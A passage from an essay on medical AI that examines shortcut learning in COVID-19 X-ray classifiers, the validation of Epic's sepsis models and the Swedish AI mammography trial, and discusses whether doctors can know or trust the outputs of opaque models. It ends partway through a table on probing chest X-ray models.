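The researchers then edited the images to test whether the markers affected the score. Replacing the marker on one negative X-ray with the marker from a positive one raised the network's score from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The reverse swap lowered the positive X-ray's score only from 99.99% to about 99%, so other features of that image must also have raised the score, whether or not they were signs of disease.

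This is the best case for explanation methods, and DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. One reason they give is that an outside test can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Their networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at both old and new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men at both, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the outside test.

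Other hospitals presumably also treat asthmatic patients with special care, so testing the pneumonia model there would probably not expose the fault in its asthma pattern. Similarly, a network that detects collapsed lungs by looking for the chest drains used to treat them could do well at every hospital and still miss an untreated case. A test restricted to untreated patients would reveal the fault, but someone has to think of running it, and explanation methods can suggest what to test.

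Explanation methods were useful here because researchers applied them to many images and checked the results by experiment. A doctor who saw one heat map with a bright corner could have done neither. The case therefore supports using explanation methods to audit models before use, which differs from the Explanation View's requirement that each doctor be offered an explanation of each output.

Developers can sometimes find shortcuts without examining a disease classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that programs detecting a single irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast, could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three collections could still contain shortcuts that the programs cannot detect. DeGrave and Janizek's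 advice includes having every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The problem isn't confined to these older networks. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of X-rays from the same institution, and its AUC was 0.76 on one and 0.67 on the other. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025), shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to certain network designs, and adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

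### Sepsis alerts, before and after

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical record software, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

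*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model gave alerts for 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 of the stays with alerts, or 12%, involved sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted. An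 alert is most useful for patients with sepsis whom clinicians have not treated promptly, but the model identified only 183 such patients, 7% of all those with sepsis.

An outside test exposed this fault, and information about the training data explained it. The model was a logistic regression, a type that people can usually read, but Epic kept it proprietary. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor might have become suspicious if an explanation had listed them as the main reason for a score. No explanation of a score would have revealed that the training data defined sepsis by billing code, but a label describing that data, like the one American regulators are about to abolish, could have revealed it.

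*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to follow than the first, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems after the new version went live. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same encounters. The more opaque model was clearly better, though Epic had also corrected some of the faults in its method. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

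The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. Michigan also had to exclude 30% of its sepsis cases because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and the model isn't reliable without one.

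How often an alert is right depends on how one counts alerts and correct predictions, which is a practical form of the generality problem. At Michigan, about 13% of the patients who set off an alert developed sepsis during their stay. But if every score above the threshold counts as an alert, and sepsis must follow within four hours, there was one case for every 69 alerts. The first figure suits a hospital that uses alerts to put patients on a watch list, and the second suits one that expects a nurse to go to the bedside each time.

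Testing a model in use is also harder than testing it on stored data, because the model can affect the outcomes it predicts. Grote and colleagues call this performativity. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, and so help make itself correct. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but point out that sepsis rates didn't change after the new version was introduced. An alert can also make itself look false by leading to treatment that prevents organ failure, because the patient then never meets the definition of sepsis.

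A model can predict sepsis well without benefiting patients. Wong and colleagues didn't design their study to measure deaths. To find out whether a model helps, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Grote and colleagues note that a model's own accuracy can't show whether doctors make more reliable decisions with it, and that the ideal test is a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the largest trial of AI in breast screening, which took place in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms, and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

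In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a system called Transpara first gave each one a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
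| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| The same, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading work in the AI group.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size (p = 0.41). The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the AI method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The result meets that standard but doesn't establish that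 AI reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity also needs some care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, gives detection rates of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women, which means about 339 cancers with AI and 264 without:

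with AI: 339 / (339 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 264 / (264 + 93) ≈ 74%

with AI, had there been 93 interval cancers: 339 / (339 + 93) ≈ 78.5%

So most of the rise came from finding about 75 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a confidence interval in which the largest fall is 0.70 per 1,000 women, or about 37 cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found within two years without AI. Finding them early may have made them easier to treat, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but only longer follow-up could show whether it is right.

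The trial justifies believing that, in this Swedish programme, radiologists who used this system in this way found a larger share of cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, raised no more false alarms, and probably didn't leave many more cancers to appear between screenings. The system's marks showed radiologists where to look, but the trial's conclusion doesn't depend on explaining the system's scores or knowing why it placed the marks where it did.

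A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results don't show that the system would do as well alone. The trial also tested the scores, the marks and the new division of work together, so it can't show which of them helped. It provides little information about one woman's score, so a radiologist who sees a 10 still has to judge whether the woman has cancer.

### How good evidence goes out of date

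Even the results of a sound trial can stop applying. *Dataset shift* occurs when a model performs worse because the data it receives differ from the data its developers used. Hatherley describes several causes. A hospital may replace its record software and start storing the same facts in a different format. Wealthier people, who tend to have different illnesses, may move into the area. After a celebrity is diagnosed with a rare disease, many worried people may get tested for it, most of them healthy.

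A model's reliability after a change depends on what has changed, so one that does well with a new scanner may still fail with new patients. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) says that differences between scanner makers, protocols and populations require local calibration and prospective testing. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish trial, describes adopting the software as "a rather low bar to get started" because a clinic only has to connect it to its existing systems. That is true of installation, but a clinic with different scanners, or one where a single radiologist already reads each mammogram, would be relying on evidence gathered under rather different conditions.

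Shortcuts make test results a less reliable guide to how a model will perform elsewhere. The trial measured outcomes rather than how Transpara reached its conclusions, so the women in it benefited even if Transpara partly relied on some quirk of the trial's scanners. But the benefit could disappear when the clinic bought new scanners, and no one could foresee this from the trial's figures.

The software changes too. The trial used version 1.7, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers the two were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how radiologists would work with the newer scores. Repeating the trial for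 each version isn't practical, since almost five years passed between its first participant and its final results. A clinic that installs a newer version therefore has to rely on the trial together with weaker evidence that the update did no harm. Because of update opacity, nobody can confirm that the update is harmless by reading the changes.

Some groups are too small for a trial to measure how reliable the system is for them. If a minority made up 5% of the AI group, or about 2,650 women, one would expect about four interval cancers among them. A count of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 3.9 per 1,000, so the trial could not show whether the system missed cancers in this minority half as often or twice as often as in other groups.

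Wong and colleagues found no sign that the sepsis model performed disproportionately badly for any group, but one of their four health systems had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### Whether monitoring can do the work of explanation

Hospitals can respond by continuing to measure a model's performance after they install it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* recommends tracking how many women the programme recalls, how many of those have cancer, and how many interval cancers appear. It also recommends recalibrating the model periodically. If this worked perfectly, a hospital would learn that a model had become unreliable without knowing anything about its inner workings.

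How well a hospital or clinic can detect a decline in a model's performance depends on how many cases it sees and how long it must wait for outcomes. At the cancer rate in the trial's AI group, a clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would have about 40 with cancer. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, screening would find 28 cancers a year instead of 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A programme ten times as large would find 280 instead of 320 and could be fairly confident that something had changed. But it would still have to wait up to two years for the interval cancers to appear. A hospital gets feedback on a sepsis model sooner, but the model's alerts affect the outcomes by which the hospital judges them.

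A sudden change in a model's average score, or in the share of patients who score above the threshold, can reveal a faulty scanner within days. The cause can also be a real change in the patients, so someone has to investigate.

Monitoring also conflicts with frequent updates. Hatherley describes *continuous updating*, in which developers keep feeding new data into a model to maintain or improve it. If the model changes every month, even a large hospital never builds up much of a record for any one version, so it has the same problem as the small clinic.

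Monitoring can show that a model's performance has declined, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the share of correct sepsis alerts falls from 25% to 15%. The hospital may be admitting healthier patients, in which case the model is working as before and may only need a new threshold. A laboratory may also have changed its units, or an update may have gone wrong. Engineers can check the inputs and run old and new versions of the model on stored cases, and explanation methods can help them decide where to look. Grote and colleagues describe making a model robust as trial and error that combines explanation methods with outside tests, knowledge of the field and retraining.

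A shortcut that works everywhere is harder to catch through monitoring because overall performance never falls. It harms only certain patients, such as those with a collapsed lung and no drain, and a hospital will notice only if it tracks their results separately. Unlike monitoring, examining a model before use can reveal such a fault before it harms anyone.

Monitoring can therefore take over much of the work of checking whether a model is still reliable, at least in large programmes with prompt feedback. Doctors can't use it to identify which of today's outputs is wrong. Explanations are supposed to help them do that, but were of little help in the experiments with clinicians.

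## Whether a doctor can gain knowledge from an opaque model and trust it

A model's record of accuracy covers many patients, but a doctor has to form a belief about one. That belief can be true, and the record can make it reasonable, yet it may still not be knowledge, like the belief based on the misfiled report. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that doctors' beliefs fall short of knowledge in this way when they use opaque systems in serious cases.

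### True beliefs that could easily have been false

In their example, an opaque system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable and believes the prediction. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The doctor can't see how the system reached its output.
2. Such systems can malfunction, and the doctor can't check whether this output is correct.
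3. The stakes are high.
4. So, from the doctor's perspective, the belief could easily be false, despite the evidence that the system is reliable.
5. A person knows something only if, from that person's perspective, the belief could not easily be false.
6. So the doctor doesn't know the patient's risk, even if the output is true.

Premise 5 is a version of the *safety condition*, under which a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. Someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago will get the time right, but would have got it wrong ten minutes earlier. The belief is true by luck, so it isn't knowledge. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes the philosopher Ernest Sosa's related distinction between success through competence and success by luck.

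If the system is working and the patient is typical, a correct output doesn't seem lucky in this sense, because small changes in the circumstances would still have led to a true belief. The belief is therefore safe by the ordinary standard, so Schmidt and colleagues need their own standard, Safety\*, which depends on the doctor's perspective. The doctor can't tell a working system from one that last night's update broke. An externalist will reply that people learn the time from working clocks without opening them to rule out a fault.

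A low probability of malfunction does not settle the matter either, because something unlikely could still easily have happened. A losing lottery ticket was very unlikely to win, yet it would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. How easily a system could have malfunctioned depends on the hospital. A malfunction is a more remote possibility if staff test the system every morning and approve each update than if the developer changes it without telling anyone. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for some hospitals and doubtful for others, at least if the doctor knows what precautions the hospital takes.

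The role of the stakes is also open to dispute. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt*, Schmidt and Steffen (2025) discuss a judge who considers a longer sentence because a system gave the offender a high risk score. Schmidt thinks that understanding such a score is harder when the decision is important. Some epistemologists, such as Jason Stanley, similarly hold that a person needs more evidence to know something when more depends on being right. Oddly, this implies that a researcher who wants a patient's risk only for a table of averages might know it, while the patient's doctor, reading the same printout, does not. It seems simpler to hold that both know it or neither does, and that the stakes affect what the doctor may do about it.

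### Whether the argument also rules out laboratory tests

Suppose a laboratory reports that a patient's blood potassium is so high that it could stop the heart. Few doctors could explain how the analyser that measured it works, analysers sometimes malfunction, and nobody can confirm the figure by looking at the patient. Yet a doctor who reads a correct report seems to know that the potassium is high.

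A defender of the argument can point to differences between a laboratory analyser and an opaque classifier. Laboratory staff understand the analyser and regularly run samples of known concentration through it, so they soon notice many faults. They know the common causes of false results, such as red blood cells that burst in the tube and release potassium. The doctor can also send a second sample, whereas running a classifier again on the same image seldom helps.

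Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, describes a deeper difference between instruments and networks. Instruments such as thermometers work through a physical process that links them to what they measure. Mercury expands when heated, whether or not anyone knows why, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before modern chemistry. Once people have established the conditions in which such an instrument works, the physical process makes its readings reliable in those conditions. A network's output depends on a function that the network learned. No comparable process guarantees that output, and people seldom know in which conditions the function will fail. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar objection to comparing models with medicines, which is that researchers can't assume a model's trial results will carry over to ordinary care, as they often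 do with a drug's.

These differences are real, but they mostly concern how well people know and monitor the ways a test fails. Alchemists understood litmus no better than a doctor understands a network. A hospital could borrow from laboratory practice and run X-rays with known diagnoses through its classifier each morning. This would catch a bad update, but not an error caused by something unusual about one patient. Laboratories have that problem too, since some people's blood contains antibodies that interfere with certain hormone tests, and control samples can't reveal this. If doctors can still learn a patient's hormone level from such a test, they can presumably learn something from a well-monitored classifier. The argument from these differences is more persuasive for predictions like the one in the example, because nobody can do a biopsy today to learn whether a cancer will return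 in eight years.

### A 98% probability about one patient

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a patient a 98% probability of pneumonia, and she does have it. The doctor probably can't know this from the probability alone, because of the *lottery problem* in epistemology. Someone who holds one of 1,000 lottery tickets has a 99.9% chance of losing, but most people wouldn't say that the holder knows, before hearing the result, that the ticket has lost. The holder can know it after reading the winning number in a newspaper, even if newspapers misprint more than one such number in a thousand. High probability therefore seems insufficient for knowledge, and something else seems to explain the difference between the two cases.

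Combining such beliefs also creates a problem. If the doctor knew, for each of 100 patients with this score, that the patient had pneumonia, it seems the doctor could also know that all 100 had it. But if the cases are independent, the probability that all 100 have it is only 0.98^100, or about 13%.

One explanation of the difference is that the newspaper report depends on which ticket won, while the odds are the same whichever ticket wins. On this account, the classifier is like the newspaper report, because it would probably have given a low score if the patient's lungs had been clear. A probability based only on her age and the time of year would be more like the lottery odds.

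The philosopher Martin Smith offers another explanation. If the newspaper is wrong, there must be some reason, such as a misprint, but an unlikely lottery ticket can win without any special reason. By this standard, a 98% score looks more like the lottery, since two in every hundred patients with that score won't have pneumonia even when the classifier works as intended. But a radiologist who is right 98% of the time when she feels sure makes errors just as often, and people readily say that she knows. Perhaps they assume that each of her errors has an explanation, such as an old scar that looked like an infection. The classifier's errors probably have explanations too, but they may be much harder to find.

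Whether this matters in practice depends on what doctors need. *Beyond Automation*, a framework for medical responsibility, asks whether a system's probability "can reasonably be treated as knowledge for this decision" in this patient. Rich (2023) discusses the view that knowledge is the standard for assertion and action. On that view, a doctor who doesn't know that a patient has pneumonia shouldn't flatly tell her that she does. The doctor might still know that about 98 of every 100 patients with her score have it, and could then tell her that and act on it.

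A probability is enough for many decisions. If leaving a pneumonia untreated is nine times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 10%. At 98%, the doctor should treat whether or not that counts as knowing the patient has it. Removing a breast requires much stronger grounds, but doctors normally get those from a biopsy or a second test rather than from deciding whether 98% counts as knowledge.

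A degree of belief also has to be justified, however, and the possibility of malfunction matters here too. Suppose that, for all the doctor can tell, there is a 5% chance that the classifier has malfunctioned and its score is worthless, and that 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia:

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 94%

The doctor should then be about 94% confident, which still clearly favours antibiotics. The possibility of malfunction, which might rule out knowledge altogether, lowers the probability only a little. A doctor who can't even roughly estimate the chance of malfunction is in a much worse position, because they don't know how far to discount the score.

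### When doctor and model disagree

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old patient with sudden breathlessness and a small blood clot in the lung. Blood thinners would stop the clot from growing, but the patient has a history of bleeding in the gut, and clinical guidelines don't settle what to do. PE-TER, an imaginary system in routine use for over five years that performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. Parker can't see the reasons for PE-TER's recommendation, and PE-TER has no access to Parker's bedside observations that the patient seemed stable and was worried about bleeding.

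When a doctor and a model disagree, the doctor has some reason to side with whichever has the better record, but no such reason if their records are equal. For example, if each is right for 90% of patients on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of patients, and each will be right in half of those cases.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens have suggested that a doctor can reasonably defer to the model even when the two are about equally confident, because the model has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. This makes sense if those experts answered the same question, such as whether a photograph shows skin cancer. It is less convincing when the doctor has evidence that the model lacks, as Parker does.

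Parker could also ignore PE-TER. Many laws and guidelines require that doctors be able to overrule a system, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that these rules don't specify when doctors should do so. They mention a roller coaster crash at the Alton Towers amusement park that seriously hurt five people after someone overruled the ride's computerised safety system. According to *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a doctor could in principle be liable for not using a high-performing system that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis, though in practice opacity and unreliable performance limit any duty to use one.

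Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor whose diagnosis the system contradicts must ask a second doctor. Parker and a colleague can exchange reasons, which Parker can't do with PE-TER. If the second doctor is also right 90% of the time and makes independent errors, whichever side the second doctor takes on a yes-or-no question will be right in 90% of cases. But doctors share training and habits. Suppose the second doctor agrees with the first in 90% of the cases that the first gets right, and also in half of those that the first gets wrong:

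second doctor agrees with the first: the first is right in 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64% of cases

second doctor agrees with the model: the model is right in 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83% of cases

Parker should therefore give a colleague's dissent more weight than a colleague's support. Pozzi and colleagues add that treatment may be too urgent to wait for a second opinion, and that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment.

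The rule also leaves cases of agreement unexamined. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term *false confirmation* for cases where doctor and model agree and are both wrong. If each is right on 90 of 100 patients and half of their errors are on the same patients, both will be right on 85, both will be wrong on five, and they will disagree on the other ten. A hospital that investigates only disagreements will miss half of the doctor's errors. It could find some of these by reviewing a random sample of the cases where the two agreed.

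Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard procedure and recommend looking for the source of the disagreement, which might be different evidence, different weights given to the same evidence, or different values. Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, or collect more evidence first. This is good advice, but a compromise isn't automatically safer than either option. A short course could cause bleeding and still fail to treat the clot. Yes-or-no diagnoses often have no middle option.

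Opacity also makes it hard to find the source of a disagreement between doctor and model. A list of PE-TER's inputs would show Parker whether the model had taken the earlier bleeding into account, but not how much weight it had given the bleeding. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes a study by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues of three radiology departments whose AI tools often disagreed with the radiologists. In only one department did the radiologists work out how their own reading related to the tool's. They were reading CT scans, so they could scroll through neighbouring slices, alter the contrast and compare earlier scans. Radiologists in the other two departments just accepted or dismissed the output. The tools' reasoning was hidden in all three departments, so the radiologists reading CT scans were helped by having more of the patient's own evidence to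 examine.

### Harmful dependence

Suppose a system warns at night that a patient who looks well is developing a deadly infection. The doctor can't assess the warning on the spot, and if it is right, a delay could be fatal. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, call a doctor's dependence on such a system harmful when being unable to assess its output morally obliges the doctor to follow it, because not following it would be a risk the doctor couldn't justify at the time.

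Following the warning may well be best for the patient. Part of the harm is to the doctor as a professional, who remains responsible for a decision that left almost no room for judgment. Doctors depend on laboratories in a similar way, but a laboratory has staff whose job is to notice faults. The paper's remedy is to design the working environment better, and a hospital might begin by assigning someone to notice faults in its models.

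Dependence may also grow if doctors lose the skills they would need to disagree with a model. Hanhart and Zohar report an observational study of endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The endoscopists found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before they began working with an AI tool, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. Other changes in the clinics or their patients could account for the fall, and a separate trial found no decline after researchers withdrew the tool.

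### Trust and reliance

Relying on something, such as a bridge, means believing or acting on the basis of it, and this is reasonable if the thing is reliable enough for the purpose. Trusting someone, such as a colleague, in the strong sense also involves thinking that they have the right motives or commitments. A colleague who breaks a promise lets someone down in a way that a collapsing bridge does not.

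In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley used this distinction to argue that medical AI can be reliable, and that doctors can rely on it, but that nobody can properly trust it:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them in the belief that they have one's interests at heart and will act accordingly.
2. An AI system has no such motives.
3. So people can rely on an AI system but can't properly trust it.

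The most common reply rejects premise 1. According to Hanhart and Zohar, Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define trusting a medical algorithm as relying on it while relaxing the monitoring of whatever makes it reliable. Duede mentions a similar view held by C. Thi Nguyen, who considers trust an unquestioning attitude that one can take even towards a rope. These replies describe a different attitude more than they refute Hatherley. Naming that attitude is useful because hospitals have to decide how closely to monitor a model after it has performed well for a year. More trust in this sense is not always better, since a hospital that has stopped checking a model won't notice when a new scanner makes it worse.

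Hanhart and Zohar adopt Ferrario's definition but argue that trust belongs with the people and institutions behind a system, such as its developer, the regulator and the hospital. In their view, doctors should rely on the output rather than trust it, and only as far as it has been validated for the patient at hand. They add that regulatory approval and published accuracy are never enough on their own to justify relying on a single output, because accuracy figures describe a population.

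That last claim is too strong. One of their examples is IDx-DR, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. In its main trial it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. A negative result is therefore right about 98.5% of the time if 10% of patients like the one being screened have the disease, and about 91% of the time if 40% do. These figures describe groups, but like those for any diagnostic test, they also give the doctor a reason to believe something about this patient. It is less clear whether the patient in Hanhart and Zohar's example belongs to such a group, because the photograph is near the lower limit of image quality at which developers validated the system.

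In the interview with Steffen, Schmidt takes a middle position. A system is trustworthy for a user only if it shares her goal and pursues it competently, using the information relevant in the context. Her trust is reasonable only if she is also in a position to know this. A classifier probably doesn't have goals, but the shared-goal condition makes sense if it means that the system predicts what the user wants to know. The algorithm that selected patients for extra care failed this condition because it predicted their costs, when hospitals wanted to know how ill they were.

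A similar dispute concerns science. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the widely held view that scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust the people who did it. On this view, trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. If a network is essentially opaque, nobody understands everything it learned, so there is nobody to trust in this way.

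Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that an opaque system must be reliable for us to rely on it, but we don't need to trust it. We can rely on it if trustworthy researchers have established its reliability in the relevant context through good tests. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. The reply seems right, although trust in people remains important. Hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model on the strength of the company's figures could reasonably feel let down by the company rather than the model.

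Doctors may have no choice but to trust opaque models. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, an interview study, one clinician says that doctors need AI specialists if they want to use such models, and adds, "You won't have to understand everything either."

### Instrument, expert or authority

Duede argues that an opaque model is neither an instrument nor an expert, which may make it harder to decide how to treat it. It lacks a thermometer's physical link to what it measures. It also differs from a computer simulation because nobody knows what principles, if any, its calculation applies.

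Experts give reasons for their claims. A physicist can reasonably accept a theorem on the word of a respected mathematician, but only because other mathematicians can examine the proof. Duede argues that nobody could evaluate a network's reasons for its outputs, even if it had any. Duede still accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, and concludes that this is a new kind of justification.

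One argument for a new category is that accuracy on test data isn't enough, since networks that do equally well in a test can behave very differently in use. This is a good objection to relying on a single test, but a weaker one against a classifier that researchers have tested in several hospitals and continue to monitor. People who know where and for whom a classifier works have the same sort of evidence that the alchemists had about litmus, though for a much less stable process.

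Calling a model an authority is a stronger claim. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma discuss Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's belief gives others a reason to disregard the rest of their evidence. If PE-TER were an authority in this sense, Parker should set aside what she saw at the bedside, which would be foolish if PE-TER had no access to it. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma accept that some outputs can stand alone, such as those of systems that detect eye disease from a photograph, but consider these exceptions.

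Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, deny medical AI any such authority on other grounds. They adopt Dylan Popowicz's view that doctors have authority because they have mastered a good method of inquiry and can tell patients what counts as a good reason. The rest of their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Authority in medicine comes from its scientific method.
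2. That method aims to find causes as well as accurate correlations.
3. Machine learning finds only correlations.
4. So medical AI is a useful tool but not an authority.

Alex John London's point about lithium is an obvious objection to premise 2, since doctors often act without knowing why a treatment works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close these gaps, for instance through randomised trials, rather than simply accepting them.

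Even if this reply is right, a trial can justify some trust in an AI system. A randomised trial can show that a drug causes patients to recover without showing how, and it can likewise show that using an AI system causes radiologists to find more cancers. If trials are part of the method that gives medicine its authority, a system that has passed one can have some of that authority for the use the trial tested. The model may also not need to make a causal claim to diagnose a patient, since a doctor who asks whether a patient has pneumonia wants a correct answer and can look up the causes of pneumonia in a textbook. The objection is much stronger against treatment recommendations like PE-TER's. Parker needs to know what a blood thinner would do to this patient, and a correlation in old records may only reflect which patients doctors chose to give it to.

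## Whether a trained model contains knowledge that people cannot easily reach

A hospital can test and monitor a model as an instrument without asking what it has learned. But some networks detect things in medical images that no doctor had noticed, which raises the question of whether they contain knowledge that medicine lacks. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from 284,335 patients. On new patients, the networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97, although eye doctors had not known of any visible difference between the two.

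Someone who says that a model "contains" such information could mean three things:

- The information is *recoverable*: someone can work it out from the numbers inside the model.
- The information is *used*: the model's output depends on it.
- The information is *statable*: a person can put it into words that others can check without the model.

### What a probe recovers

A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes a trained network's internal values as input. DenseNet-121, for instance, reduces each X-ray to 1,024 numbers just before its final layer. To test whether those numbers contain information about a patient's sex, a researcher freezes the network, records the numbers for thousands of X-rays, and trains the probe to predict sex from a weighted sum of them. If the probe does well on new patients, the information can be recovered from the numbers.

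Probes can recover information that experts can't see. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a probe with three radiologists, who each had over ten years' experience, on 480 chest X-rays. It reports that the model encoded patients' sex, age and race beyond human levels.

But a probe's success may depend little on what the network learned in training. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, trained probes to predict race from a DenseNet-121 that had learned to detect disease. The probes' AUC was 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the racial group. It was 0.77 to 0.79 with a version of the network trained only on everyday photographs, which can't have learned to detect signs of race in X-rays. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75, so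 some information about race evidently survives almost any processing of the image.

### Testing whether the model uses it

Suppose a network's last inner layer produces just two numbers, a and b. The difference a − b is positive for men and negative for women, so a probe that computes it can identify sex perfectly. The network bases its pneumonia score on the sum a + b. For a man with a = 3 and b = 1, the difference is 2 and the sum is 4. If a researcher swaps the two values, the difference becomes −2, which indicates a woman, but the sum is still 4, so the network doesn't use sex in its score. If the score depended on 2a + b instead, the same swap would lower that total from 7 to 5, which would be evidence that the network uses sex.

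Glocker and colleagues make the same point with an example about colours and shapes. They conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses some information.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) separately measured how well patient characteristics could be recovered from a model and how much the model used them. They studied 230,697 X-rays and six existing image models, some trained on everyday photographs and others on medical images. For each of 24 characteristics, they removed the part of a model's internal values that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained the final classifier and measured how much worse it became at detecting ten findings, such as fluid around the lung.

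| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Fall in AUC for the findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

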